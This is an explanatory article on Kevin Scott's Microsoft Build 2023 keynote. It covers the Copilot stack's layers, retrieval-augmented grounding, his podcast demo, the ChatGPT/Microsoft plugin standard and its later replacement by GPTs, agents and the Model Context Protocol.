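# Kevin Scott's Microsoft Build 2023 keynote: the Copilot stack, plugins and safety

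## The keynote, its setting and its reception

Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, gave the keynote "The era of the AI Copilot" in Seattle on 23 May 2023, the first morning of Build, the company's annual conference for software developers. Greg Brockman, president and co-founder of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, joined him for part of it. Scott explained how developers could build the AI assistants that Microsoft calls copilots, using a layered design it had named the Copilot stack. He also covered how plugins connect these assistants to other software and, briefly, where safety measures belong.

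### The basic terms

A large language model is a program that, after training on a large amount of text, can predict how a passage continues. Andrej Karpathy, a researcher at OpenAI, explained this training at Build that same afternoon in *State of GPT* (Karpathy, 2023). It starts with a large download of public text. Software splits the text into tokens, which average about three-quarters of a word, and gives each distinct token a number, which turns the text into one very long list of integers. Training then adjusts the model until it predicts the next integer in the list well. Three more stages turn this predictor into an assistant: training it further on sample answers, training a second model to score answers, and using reinforcement learning to push the first model towards answers that score highly.

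GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model at the time of the talk, is a large language model. It is also a foundation model, a large, general AI model on which developers can build many different applications. A prompt is the text that a user or program gives the model to respond to. Developers usually reach such a model through an API, a defined way for one program to request data or actions from another. Their software sends a prompt to a remote server and gets text back.

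Microsoft defines a copilot as an application that uses a large language model, usually through conversation, to help a person with a complex mental task. Its examples that day ranged from writing a sales pitch to planning a themed dinner party. The word implies that the person stays in charge. CNBC's report of the conference, which Newsio (2023) republished, contrasted the term with Autopilot, Tesla's name for its driver-assistance system.

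### Scott and the months before Build

On paper, Scott was an unlikely person to lead Microsoft into AI. In *The man who put Microsoft in the AI lead*, a profile that the news site Semafor published on the day of the talk, Albergotti (2023) wrote that Scott grew up poor in a small Virginia town and completed most of a doctorate in computer science at the University of Virginia. Scott then worked as an engineer at Google and later led engineering and operations at LinkedIn. After Microsoft bought LinkedIn, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made him Microsoft's chief technology officer.

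In 2019 Scott led Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion. Earlier kinds of AI model had stopped improving beyond a certain size, but OpenAI expected a newer kind, the transformer, to keep improving as it grew. The investment rested on this hypothesis, and to test it Microsoft built a supercomputer under Scott's direction with 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic in training. Scott told Albergotti that progress at times seemed to slow or stop, and that plenty of people thought the money was wasted. *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*, published in February 2023 by the technology strategy newsletter Stratechery, called the arrangement nearly unprecedented in the industry, since Microsoft put up all the money and staked its future on a startup that had then proved little. By May 2023 Scott managed the partnership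 and had a second title, executive vice president of AI. The title was new enough that *An AI Guide to Microsoft Build 2023* (NatalieM, 2023), a post on Microsoft's own Azure blog, still gave the old one, "Technology and Research".

The first copilot was GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code to programmers. Microsoft previewed it in 2021 and announced its general release at Build a year later. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022. Scott spoke at a conference in San Francisco the following week. Fortune (2022) reported that he still used GitHub Copilot as his example and said it let people write complex code without a computer science degree.

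In February, Microsoft put an AI chatbot into its Bing search engine and Edge browser (Microsoft, 2023). On 14 March, Brockman demonstrated GPT-4 in a live video, according to Cliffipedia's *Greg Brockman*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. OpenAI introduced plugins for ChatGPT the same month, and Microsoft announced plugins for Bing in May. Over the spring, Microsoft also announced copilots for its office software, business applications and security products. When Scott spoke, more than 4,500 companies were using OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud computing service.

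### Who announced what

Build 2023 was the conference's first in-person meeting in four years. Microsoft's *Seattle Event Guide* listed the opening morning as a single two-hour keynote, and the timetable on the Azure blog gave Scott and Brockman the middle forty minutes. Press accounts often didn't distinguish between the speakers. Albergotti, for example, credited Scott with unveiling the new tools, but Nadella had already announced the Copilot stack by the time Scott began. In the excerpts from his speech in CRN's *Microsoft Build 2023* (2023), Nadella told the audience that Microsoft had built all its copilots on "one common architectural stack" and would now open it to them.

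| Speaker | Scheduled start | What the speaker presented |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella | 9:00 | Bing as the default search engine in ChatGPT; Windows Copilot; the Copilot stack and a plugin format shared with OpenAI; Azure AI Studio, a toolkit for building AI applications; Microsoft Fabric, a data analytics product |
| Kevin Scott, with Greg Brockman | 9:25 | An explanation of the stack and of plugins; a copilot that Scott had built, with its code |
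| Scott Guthrie, head of cloud and AI, with colleagues | 10:05 | GitHub Copilot X, which adds a chat window to the coding tool; prompt flow, for designing and testing chains of model calls; Azure AI Content Safety, a filtering service |

Scott's part was therefore mostly teaching. Apart from the sample code, it held little that was new to anyone who had listened to Nadella.

Video Highlight's *The era of the AI Copilot*, a machine-made summary of the recording, gives the fullest outline of what Scott covered. It gets some details wrong, for example calling Sarah Bird, who led responsible AI work at Microsoft, "Sara Boyd", but its order of topics matches the press reports. Scott began with the thrill of writing his first program in the early 1980s. He then presented Azure as the cloud for AI and Windows as the best system to develop on, because developers would soon be able to run some models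 on the PC and others in the cloud. He defined a copilot and then brought on Brockman.

After Brockman left, Scott argued for building on a platform. He said a company that wants a copilot for lawyers, doctors or insurance claims could not afford to build everything underneath it from scratch, and cited Bill Gates's idea that a platform's value lies in what it does for the people who build on it. He went through the three layers of the stack, demonstrated a copilot that writes and posts social media notices for his podcast, and briefly discussed safety. He ended with an anecdote from his internship at Microsoft Research, where he had met Murray Sargent, the engineer who worked out how to get Microsoft's software past the memory limit of early PCs. Scott urged the audience to do something that would leave others equally in awe, then handed over to Guthrie.

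Scott did not claim to know what that something might be. "Platform builders are pretty miserable at answering that question in general," he told Albergotti in an interview. He also told a Microsoft writer that developers, not Microsoft, would eventually build most of the world's copilots.

### Brockman on GPT-4

Brockman said that ChatGPT's success had come as a surprise, although OpenAI had been working towards a chat system for years and had an early version called WebGPT. By his account, the breakthrough came when OpenAI trained GPT-4 to follow instructions and found that it could hold a conversation. ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and GPT-4 only the following March, but GPT-4 already existed in the summer of 2022. Stratechery's *Windows and the AI Platform Shift* quoted Nadella as saying that morning that he had been trying it out that summer, when it was called DV3.

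After several failed attempts to improve on GPT-3, its 2020 model, OpenAI rebuilt its whole training infrastructure and then succeeded. Brockman compared the work to building a rocket, where every part must meet tight tolerances. He gave much of the credit to boring engineering, such as tracking down bugs in checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training.

This is plausible but hard to check. Fortune (2023) reported that when OpenAI released GPT-4, it withheld the model's size, its training data and the number of chips it needed, and accounts of the talk don't provide those details. The lesson also suited Microsoft, which sells infrastructure. In an earlier Microsoft article about its supercomputers, Brockman had called designing them jointly with Azure "crucial" to OpenAI's training.

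He was more concrete about price, telling Scott that OpenAI had cut its prices by 70 percent two years earlier and by 90 percent in the past year, and that he expected to do the same again with new models. (If both cuts applied to one service, a customer would pay 3 percent of the original price.) "GPT-4 right now, it's expensive, it's not fully available," he said. According to a developer's blog, Michael's Coding Spot (2023), a query of about 750 words cost roughly $0.002 with the model behind ChatGPT and about twenty times as much, or four cents, with GPT-4. That would add up for an assistant that Microsoft meant to put in front of every Windows 11 user, and the blog expected the company to start charging extra after a while.

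Brockman finished by saying that he thought OpenAI and even Microsoft were badly placed to "really go into specific domains", such as law, and make the technology useful there. Scott built on this point by saying, "You all are the ones who are going to make AI great," which CNBC quoted.

### Reception

Hardly anyone reviewed Scott's talk itself. The longest press report on it, ITPro Today's *Microsoft Build* (2023), quotes both men at length but does not evaluate the talk. Redmond Magazine's *Build 2023 Highlights* (2023) briefly described the stack as a "series of handholds" for developers. Even a Microsoft developer blog's round-up of 1 June listed the stack among Nadella's announcements and described Scott's session only as background on the partnership and a chat with Brockman (Microsoft, 2023).

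Albergotti called Scott's views on AI some of the more "level-headed" to be found. He was judging Scott rather than the keynote, based on Scott's support for regulation and his 2020 book, *Reprogramming the American Dream*, which argues that AI will be good for jobs on balance. In the same profile, an unnamed technology executive raised an objection that applies to the keynote's premise. The executive doubted that natural language would replace menus and links, because people would not trust a copilot to book their flights or buy things for them. Scott's demonstration partly answered this, since nothing went out until he had read it and clicked yes, but that step gives up some of the convenience.

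Investors liked the conference as a whole. Analysts at the bank Mizuho, who already rated Microsoft's shares a buy, called the pace of its work in generative AI "stunning". A Stratechery essay offered an answer to the publication's long-standing question of why a new company would choose Microsoft. It argued that an assistant that searches a firm's documents, messages and meetings gets more useful with every Microsoft product the firm adopts. The essay is mainly about Nadella and Windows, and covers the Copilot stack in half a sentence. It also repeats an earlier warning that startups, which were part of Scott's audience, should feel threatened.

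The sceptics also wrote about the whole event. In *Microsoft Build 2023*, an assessment for the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, Foley (2023) objected that the company was presenting copilots and plugins as already available when, outside Bing and GitHub, they were not. Only 20 customers were in the early-access programme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, and Microsoft had given neither a price nor a release date. "Enough AI smoke," she wrote, and turned to the other news. The criticism is fair for the products Nadella announced but applies less to Scott's material, because Microsoft had released Semantic Kernel, its toolkit for the middle layer of the stack, as open source in March, and Scott put the code for his demonstration on GitHub. However, developers who wanted GPT-4 as the underlying model might still have had to wait, as Brockman had conceded.

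TechTalks' *The uncomfortable truth of Microsoft’s Build Conference* (2023) raised another complaint, calling it "a bit unsettling" to hear ChatGPT discussed as if it were a Microsoft product. Scott's session is an obvious example, with OpenAI's president on stage to help explain a Microsoft platform. The article also cited a warning from Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, that Microsoft held rights to the software and the trained models and could cut OpenAI off at any point.

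Working developers were milder. Michael's Coding Spot described the conference as heavy on marketing and, at first glance, like "throwing stuff against a wall", but concluded that Microsoft was being smart. It linked to Scott's keynote without discussing it. SQLServerCentral's *AI Thoughts on the Build Keynote*, an editorial for database professionals, covered only Nadella's half hour. Its author asked how a user could tell that a summary of a PDF, or a change to a legal document, was slightly wrong, and disliked the idea of a shopping list going straight to the delivery company Instacart because someone wrote a plugin to make money. The author was still willing to use a copilot for tedious work if a person checked the result.

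## The Copilot stack, layer by layer

The Copilot stack has three layers. The top layer is the front end, the part of the application that the user sees. Below it, the orchestration layer prepares prompts for the model and deals with the answers. The bottom layer is the foundation models and the computers that run them. When an employee asks a company's copilot how past contracts dealt with late deliveries, the question passes down through the layers and the answer comes back up. Microsoft used a similar question as an example that week.

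### The front end

In older software, developers spend much of their time guessing what users will want and connecting each menu item or button to code. Scott argued that natural language removes some of the guessing, because users can state what they want. Developers then have to decide what the copilot should and should not be able to do. ITPro Today quoted Scott describing foundation models as "sort of like a big bucket of unrestrained capability", which the developer often has to restrict to one domain. His example was GitHub Copilot, which he said is designed to stick to programming problems and leave out distractions such as the Taco Bell menu, according to Video Highlight.

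Microsoft offered design patterns for this layer, but most of the work is the developer's.

### Orchestration

The front end passes the employee's question to the orchestration layer, which Scott called the copilot's business logic. A program in this layer screens the prompt, adds standing instructions and relevant documents, and sends the result to a model. When the answer arrives, the program screens that too, and it may call a plugin to fetch information or carry out an action. It also keeps a record of the conversation so follow-up questions make sense. For a long task, such as writing a book, the orchestration layer also splits the work into steps and runs them according to a generated plan.

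Scott said each Microsoft team that built a copilot first wrote its own orchestration layer, until the company settled on Semantic Kernel. Sam Schillace, a deputy chief technology officer with early access to GPT-4, had started that project in mid-2022, according to VSLive!'s *Plugins Planners Personas Adventures in GPT4 with Semantic Kernel*. Semantic Kernel is a software kit for calling models from conventional programming languages, with components for memory, orchestration and plugins. Scott also pointed to LangChain, an open-source alternative from outside Microsoft, and said developers could write their own orchestration layer. Prompt flow, which Guthrie presented later that morning, was a visual alternative. With any of these tools, the developer still has to write the instructions, choose the documents and decide what the copilot may do.

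Scott described the metaprompt as instructions that the copilot receives on every turn of the conversation. Developers use it to define a personality, teach the copilot new abilities and make it safer. The program has to send it every time because the model keeps no memory between calls. Sato (2023), a Microsoft engineer, gave a small code example in *Microsoft Build 2023 Updates*. The program sends GPT-4 four pieces of text in a single request: an instruction to be a helpful assistant, a question about who won the 2020 World Series, the earlier answer that the Dodgers won, and a new question asking where it was played. Without the earlier exchange, nothing in the request would show that "it" meant the World Series.

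Grounding, in Scott's description, means adding context to the prompt to help the model respond. The developer of the contracts copilot might use the metaprompt to limit the model to discussing contracts and to require it to name the one it relies on. This text stays the same for every question, while grounding adds the clauses on late delivery for this question and different clauses for the next. Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples, which changes its internal numbers before any user asks anything. With grounding, the developer can add a contract signed this morning to the searchable collection by lunchtime without retraining the model.

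### How retrieval works

A model accepts only a limited number of tokens, so developers can't ground the contracts copilot by pasting every contract into the prompt. Instead, they can use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) to find the few relevant passages and include only those.

Software first splits the contracts into passages. An embedding model converts each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, and the software stores the vectors in an index. The model is trained so that passages with similar meanings get vectors that lie close together. When the employee asks a question, the same model converts it into a vector, and a search returns the passages whose vectors are nearest. The orchestration layer adds the text of those passages to the prompt, and the foundation model writes an answer.

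A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a passage's vector *d*:

cos θ = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

Cosine similarity equals 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. All the vectors here have length 1, so the similarity is found by multiplying their matching numbers and adding the results. If the question is (0.6, 0.8), a clause on late delivery at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96. A clause on parking at (0.8, −0.6) scores 0.48 − 0.48 = 0, so the search picks the delivery clause.

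Comparing the question with every stored vector is impractical for most large collections. Sato explained that search systems therefore use approximate methods, which are much faster. Microsoft's search service could also combine vectors with keyword search and then re-rank the results with models from Bing.

Grounding can't guarantee a correct answer. The contract in the index may be out of date or wrong. The search may miss the relevant clause, either because an approximate method skipped it or because its wording places its vector too far from the question's vector. Even when the prompt contains the right clause, the model can misinterpret it, for instance by overlooking an exception. If the copilot shows the passages it used, users who check them can catch such mistakes more easily.

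At the following year's conference, Guthrie, Lamanna and Boyd (2024) acknowledged in *Microsoft Build 2024* that copilots that assemble their own answers from documents and actions are "a little non-deterministic". Customers found the first 80 percent of a copilot easy to build but wanted exact control over the most important 20 percent. For that 20 percent, Microsoft let developers script the conversation by hand.

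### Models and infrastructure

The finished prompt goes to a foundation model, and Scott described three ways for developers to get one. The easiest is to use a hosted model such as GPT-4, which Microsoft runs on Azure. If prompting isn't enough, developers can supply training examples and have Microsoft host a fine-tuned version. Scott said this option would soon cover GPT-4. Developers can also bring their own model. They can train one from scratch or use Azure's model catalogue to get an open one from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models.

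All of these need hardware, which can be Azure's data centres or, for smaller models, a Windows PC. A developer who uses a hosted model doesn't have to write any code at this level, but one who brings their own has to choose it, deploy it and keep it running.

### The Podcast Copilot

The copilot that Scott demonstrated used most of these parts. By his own account, his team had to keep reminding him to write posts for his podcast, *Behind the Tech*. On stage, the copilot turned the audio of an episode with the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson into a post on LinkedIn. The file that accompanies the code, in Microsoft's *Podcast Copilot* (2023), lists the steps:

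| Step | Component | Where it ran | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribe the audio | Whisper, a speech recognition model | Scott's PC | Foundation model, self-supplied |
| Find the guest's name in the transcript | Dolly 2, an open language model from the company Databricks | Scott's PC | Foundation model, self-supplied |
| Fetch a biography of the guest | Bing search API | Azure | Orchestration: grounding |
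| Write the post from the transcript and biography | GPT-4 | Azure | Foundation model, hosted |
| Write a prompt for an image | GPT-4 | Azure | Foundation model, hosted |
| Draw the image | DALL-E 2, an image model | Azure | Foundation model, hosted |
| Approve or reject the result | The user | Scott's PC | Front end |
| Publish on LinkedIn | A LinkedIn plugin and a model able to call it | Azure and LinkedIn | Orchestration: plugin execution |

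LangChain passes the output of each step to the next. Scott could have used Semantic Kernel, so his choice of LangChain somewhat supported his assurance that developers could pick their own tools. The mix of local and hosted models also illustrated his earlier point about applications that run partly on the PC and partly in the cloud.

It is an unusual copilot, though, because the user supplies an audio file instead of holding a conversation, and the steps always run in the same order. An error in one step can also spread to later ones. If Dolly 2 picked out the wrong name, Bing would return the wrong biography and GPT-4 would write a fluent post about the wrong person. The user's approval is the only step that would catch this.

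Outsiders could not reproduce the whole demonstration at the time. They had to apply for access to Azure's OpenAI service, and the DALL-E models were still in private preview. The last step was impossible for them because the models that could call plugins had not been released. The following April, Microsoft (2024) announced a workshop in which developers could build a similar application with Azure OpenAI and the company's low-code tools.

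### The argument for building on a platform

Scott's argument about how developers should spend their effort starts from the premise that foundation models are reusable and keep improving. With earlier kinds of machine learning, a team had to collect data and then choose, train, test and deploy a model for each application. About four years before the talk, Scott and his colleagues had hypothesised that large language models would make most of this work unnecessary. He therefore wanted developers to be able to start "even when the model itself isn't complete or perfect" (quoted in Computer Weekly's *Build an AI for business*, 2023).

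This premise has held up well. A year later, in *Microsoft Build 2024*, Scott (2024) said that a call to OpenAI's new GPT-4o cost a twelfth as much as a call to the original GPT-4 and began returning text six times as fast. He also showed a version of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model running on a phone and giving answers roughly equivalent to ChatGPT's from about a year earlier. These were a supplier's own comparisons, but anyone who had built on GPT-4 in 2023 could now run the same application for much less.

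Scott's second premise is that a separate model for every field, such as law, medicine or insurance claims, would cost too much. That is clearly true of a model on the scale of GPT-4. It is a reason to share models, but Microsoft is not the only place to get them. Scott's own demonstration used Dolly 2, an open model from another company.

Scott put his third premise most bluntly, saying "the model is not your product". Unless a company sells infrastructure, he said, the model is only infrastructure for whatever it does sell. Developers should therefore start with an unmet need, get something to users quickly and improve it from what they learn.

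Sal Khan, the founder of the education charity Khan Academy, gave the best support for this when he joined Scott on stage in 2024. A tutoring program has to lead students to an answer without giving it to them. Khan's team also had to work out guardrails, privacy and school standards, and test the system constantly. But Khan admitted that some demonstrations of new models had made him wonder whether his application was still relevant.

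That worry points to a tension in Scott's argument, because models that keep improving may take over features that developers have built on top of them. Microsoft was also selling its own copilots, and in the same 2024 speech Scott described merging them into "one logical Microsoft Copilot" that would work across all its products. A developer with a general office assistant would compete with the company that supplied its models. Specialised knowledge of law or teaching offers better protection, which fits Scott and Brockman's advice to go into specific domains.

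Microsoft also had an interest in the conclusion, since it sells nearly everything below the front end. In his interview with a Microsoft writer that week, Scott said that trying out an idea would be easier on Azure "than it will be any other way". His premises support using a shared model on somebody's cloud, or even on a PC, but they don't establish that Azure is the easiest place to do it. Bill Gates's definition of a platform would be a fairer test, since it requires a platform to have more economic value for all its users combined than for the company that made it. Nobody could have measured that in May 2023, when most of the copilots in question did not yet exist.

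Another objection is that a developer who adopts the whole stack depends on one supplier to maintain every part of it. We can now judge how serious this is from what happened in the three years after the keynote.

### What became of the stack

Microsoft still used the name "Copilot stack" in 2024. Scott talked about "completing the stack" with cheaper models and more tools. The next day, Charles Lamanna, who led business applications, demonstrated Copilot Studio, a tool for building copilots with little code. In his demo, a customer of a fictional phone company was paying about $230 a month, and the copilot found a $150 plan in the company's documents. To build the copilot, the developer typed instructions, which Lamanna compared to metaprompts, and selected the sources. The software created the embeddings and vector database automatically.

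Lamanna also introduced copilots that start working when data in another system changes, without a conversation. Microsoft called this an agent capability, and "agent" soon became the main term. CRN's *Microsoft Build 2025* (2025) reported that Nadella was describing an "agentic web" by that year's conference, with a product called Foundry for building applications and agents. Foundry had absorbed Azure AI Studio, according to Fishchuk's *Azure AI Services Consolidation Trend*. In its June 2026 overview of that year's Build, Microsoft (2026) called the whole offering the Microsoft Agent Platform.

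| Part of the stack | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overall name | Copilot stack | Microsoft Agent Platform |
| Orchestration | Semantic Kernel, prompt flow | Microsoft Agent Framework |
| Standing instructions | Metaprompt | Instructions |
| Grounding | Azure AI Studio, Azure Cognitive Search | Microsoft IQ, which includes Foundry IQ |
| Hosted models | Mainly OpenAI's | OpenAI's, Anthropic's, Microsoft's own and others |

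The layered design has outlasted the name "Copilot stack". Forrester's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) noted that most of the event was about the layers of a stack: infrastructure, models and tools, the software that runs agents, developer tools, and security. Grounding has become more prominent. Microsoft (2026) told its business partners that context had replaced model capability as a primary barrier to adoption, though it was also selling them a product for supplying context. In November 2026, Brady announced in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (2026) that Foundry IQ's index of documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's file-sharing service, was generally available and that a dedicated retrieval model was in preview.

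The orchestration tools did not last as well. Microsoft merged Semantic Kernel and AutoGen, its toolkit for coordinating multiple agents, into the Agent Framework. Microsoft (2026) released version 1.0 in April. Semantic Kernel still gets bug fixes and security patches but no new features, according to a Microsoft statement in VentureBeat's *Microsoft retires AutoGen and debuts Agent Framework to unify and govern*.

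Microsoft will close Prompt flow on 20 April 2027, less than four years after announcing it at Build. In *Prompt flow is being retired*, Satsangi (2026) warned customers that some applications would need redesigning, and promised security fixes until the closing date. But according to Microsoft's migration guide, the container images, the packaged software that many deployments run on, no longer get security updates, so customers who rely on them have less time than the official date suggests.

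Hosted models also expire. According to a summary on the news site baeke.info (2026), standard deployments in Foundry switch automatically to a newer model when the old one is retired. Developers can turn this off, but then the deployment stops working on the retirement date. Either way, developers have to retest a product they hadn't planned to change.

Dependence on OpenAI, however, has fallen. The Agent Framework connects to models from Anthropic, Google and Amazon, and to those on the developer's own machine. Futurum Group's *Microsoft Build 2026* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Claude had become a first-class option in Microsoft's model router, which chooses a model for each request. The framework is also open source, so developers could keep using their copy if Microsoft stopped developing it, although they would have to maintain it themselves.

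On this record, the objection about a single supplier was right about the tools and less so about the models. The record also gives some unplanned support to Scott's third premise. A team can take its understanding of users, its organised documents and its good tests to a new framework, but it has to redo much of the work it put into prompt flow diagrams.

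## Plugins and the standard shared with OpenAI

A language model on its own can only produce text. It can write "book the nine o'clock flight", but other software has to send the booking to the airline. In 2023, Microsoft and OpenAI used "plugin" to mean a connection to an API, along with a description of it, that lets a model fetch data or act in another system.

The speaker who called plugins "the actuators of the digital world" at Build was almost certainly Kevin Scott. Actuators are the parts of a machine that turn a signal into movement. Redmond Magazine credited the phrase to Kevin Scott, but Visual Studio Magazine credited it to Scott Guthrie. Video Highlight's outline of the recording places "actuators" in Kevin Scott's talk, before Guthrie came on stage. The sentence that names Guthrie also credits him with introducing the Copilot stack, which Nadella had already announced.

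### How a plugin worked

Suppose a travel agency wanted to let ChatGPT users search its flights. According to *ChatGPT plugins*, OpenAI's March 2023 launch announcement, the agency's developer needed an API and two files. The first, a short manifest, contains the plugin's name, separate descriptions for users and the model, the login method and a link to the second file. The second file describes the API in a common format called OpenAPI. It lists each operation the service offers and the information that operation needs, such as a destination and a date.

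Users chose which plugins to turn on when they started a conversation. ChatGPT added the documentation for those plugins to the prompt, so a service could be added without retraining the model. If the user asked about flights to San Francisco, the model could select the travel plugin and write a request in the format given in its API description. Ordinary software sent the request and added the reply to the prompt. The model then answered the user or made another request.

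The model's choice of plugin depended heavily on the plugin's description. OpenAI's sample manifest for a to-do list plugin described it to the model only as "An app for managing a user's TODOs". A vague description could therefore make a plugin fail even if its code worked. Each plugin's documentation also took up some of the limited space in the prompt.

Microsoft's example was a copilot that would arrange a salesperson's trip to San Francisco in line with the company's travel policy. When the copilot checks the policy and looks up flights, it only reads information, and the salesperson can catch a mistake before it costs anything. But booking the trip spends money and changes records in another system, so someone may have to undo a mistake.

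Microsoft's later documentation uses a travel budget to show the difference between retrieving data and changing it. When a user asks how much is left, the copilot sends a GET request, the standard way to fetch something on the web, and reports $5,000. When the user asks it to charge $500 for Megan's airline ticket, the copilot changes the record and reports that $4,500 remains. As a precaution, OpenAI limited its own web-browsing plugin to GET requests in 2023 so that the plugin could not submit forms.

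Plugins could also supply grounding. John Montgomery, who managed Microsoft's AI platform, told Microsoft's writer that a plugin provides a reusable pattern for loading company data into a model and sets limits on its use.

### One format for five assistants

OpenAI at first called its plugin format "an early attempt" and expected open standards to emerge for connecting applications to AI. Two months later, Microsoft announced that it was adopting this "open plugin standard". Developers would be able to write one plugin for ChatGPT, Bing, Windows Copilot, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Dynamics 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant for sales and other business software. Microsoft added that applications other companies built on Azure's OpenAI service would support the format by default.

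On stage, Brockman said a developer could build something once and any AI could use it, according to Video Highlight. He compared plugins to a basic web server, where a few simple ideas are enough to make something powerful. He thought OpenAI and Microsoft were badly placed to learn every field themselves, and he saw plugins as a way for developers to apply their knowledge of their own fields. Any developer would be able to "bring all the power of any domain into ChatGPT", as quoted by ITPro Today.

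ChatGPT had dozens of plugins at the time. Microsoft promised more than 50 for Microsoft 365 Copilot, from partners such as Adobe, Atlassian and Thomson Reuters, but only for customers in its early-access programme. It expected thousands more by the product's general release. Microsoft (2023) said these would come from existing Teams message extensions, which are add-ins for its workplace chat program, and from Power Platform connectors, which link its business tools to other services. Both were Microsoft's own formats, so the expected thousands reflected how many add-ons it already had and were only weak evidence of demand for the format it shared with OpenAI.

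In a simulated demonstration, an employee of the advertising company Dentsu used Microsoft 365 Copilot with the project tracker Jira and an in-house tool for finding media. Both worked through their existing Teams extensions, with no new code.

### The end of ChatGPT plugins

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, expressed doubts about plugins almost immediately. Raza Habib, head of the AI company Humanloop, had joined about 20 developers at a meeting with him. In *OpenAI's plans according to Sam Altman*, Habib (2023) reported Altman as saying that plugins other than browsing did not yet seem to have product-market fit, meaning enough demand to show that people wanted them. Altman suggested that many companies that thought they wanted their apps inside ChatGPT really wanted ChatGPT inside their apps. He also did not expect plugins to come to OpenAI's API soon, although OpenAI had said in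 March that it planned to let developers use them in their own applications.

These are Habib's paraphrases, and the post did not stay up long. Plushcap's *Humanloop on HN* lists a discussion of the post on 31 May, eight days after the keynote, and another on 3 June about its removal at OpenAI's request.

In *ChatGPT Plugins Don't Have PMF*, Rickard gave the best-known explanation for the weak demand, arguing that chat was the wrong interface. People who know what they want can often get it with a few clicks on a website, and those who don't will struggle to steer the model towards it by typing. Someone booking a restaurant, for example, can scan a page of times and prices more quickly than a conversation.

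Rickard offered this as one hypothesis among several. GPT-4 might be choosing the wrong plugins, or failing at tasks that needed several calls in a row. Its limit of 25 messages every three hours might stop people before they found a use for plugins. Or a plugin system tied to a single model might never attract enough users. The available evidence doesn't show which of these was the cause, and there could have been more than one.

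In November 2023 OpenAI introduced GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that a user sets up for one purpose with instructions, reference files and optional "actions" that call an outside API. It removed plugins from ChatGPT's home screen at the same time, and just before Christmas it emailed plugin developers to suggest that they switch to GPTs. Several objected, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Pissed Off Developers by Phasing Out Plugins for GPTs*. People can build a GPT by chatting, without writing code, but these developers found plugins more capable.

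OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations on 19 March 2024, according to *Plugin Store and New Chats With Plugins*, a notice on its developer forum. Users could continue existing conversations until 9 April, less than eleven months after the keynote.

OpenAI counted a little more than 1,000 plugins in the plugin store at the end, and already hundreds of thousands of GPTs in the new GPT Store. The comparison favors GPTs because many need only a few paragraphs of instructions, whereas a plugin needed a working API. OpenAI cited the adoption of GPTs as its reason for closing plugins, but by then plugins had been off the home screen for over four months.

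### What Microsoft did with its plugins

Microsoft took longer, and its consumer and business products diverged. On 29 February 2024, weeks before ChatGPT's plugins closed, it announced plugins for popular apps in Copilot, the consumer assistant that grew out of Bing Chat. Windows Central's *Copilot continues to improve now featuring plugins for some awesome applications* (2024) lists six that its writer could use: Search, Instacart, Kayak, Klarna, OpenTable and Shop.

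Microsoft had also copied OpenAI in adopting GPTs, but it removed GPTs from consumer Copilot on 14 July 2024. According to Microsoft's *End of support for Copilot GPTs in Copilot Pro*, the company was still evaluating its strategy for consumer extensions and wanted to focus on the core product. When it released a redesigned Copilot that October, plugins were first on a user's list of missing features in Neowin's *Microsoft Copilot's latest refresh*. The update disabled even Microsoft's own plugin for connecting a phone.

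Microsoft kept plugins for business customers in a narrower form. In November 2023 it released search-based plugins for Microsoft 365 Copilot to organisations that opted in. Connell (2024), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Developer GA*, wrote that over the following year Copilot often failed to use a Teams extension when it should have, and developers had to do much more work than they expected to fix this. Most customers in the private preview asked for a way to call their APIs directly.

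Most organisations had no OpenAPI description of their APIs, and models worked poorly with many of the existing descriptions because these lacked clear explanations of each operation and its inputs.

In October 2024 Microsoft made API plugins generally available, but only inside "declarative agents", which are versions of Copilot that a developer sets up for a particular job. Users could no longer call a plugin from the main chat. The Teams extensions, which were supposed to supply many of the thousands of plugins promised, were still in preview 17 months after the keynote and did not work in the new agents.

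### The Model Context Protocol

In 2024 Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude, made the next attempt at a shared format by publishing the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. A developer runs an MCP server, a program that gives an assistant a list of tools with each tool's description and accepted inputs. The model picks a tool, the server runs it, and the result goes back into the prompt.

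An MCP server works much like a 2023 plugin, but developers write it for models, while a plugin usually exposed an API that a company had designed for other programs. An MCP server can also run on the user's computer.

Scott made the case for MCP in May 2025, the evening before that year's Build began. He said AI agents would reach their potential only if they could "talk to everything in the world" (GeekWire, 2025). He compared MCP to HTTP, the protocol that browsers use to fetch web pages. Both are simple, and developers can add to them without replacing the whole system. He argued that the web would have become less interesting if the first browser makers had controlled it through their own protocols. GeekWire noted that critics had accused Microsoft of trying to do this in the 1990s.

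Scott said it did not matter whether Microsoft's view or another large company's won. The aim was to "get to the thing that's really ubiquitous as quickly as humanly possible". In an interview with the publication Every, he gave more practical reasons. He wanted all of Microsoft's internal systems to use one protocol with its agents, so that customers would not have to deal with the divisions between its teams. He also valued an open system because people could build and distribute things without a gatekeeper's permission. He admitted that he did not know what MCP's security model should be.

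This argument suited a company that sells a platform, since every new MCP server would make Microsoft's agents more useful. But Microsoft was also giving up some control by backing a standard from Anthropic, a rival of its partner OpenAI. At Build it announced MCP support in Windows, Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry. Nadella imagined "every business application" appearing as an MCP server. OpenAI adopted the protocol the same year, according to Timms (2026), in *What Happened to ChatGPT Plugins?*

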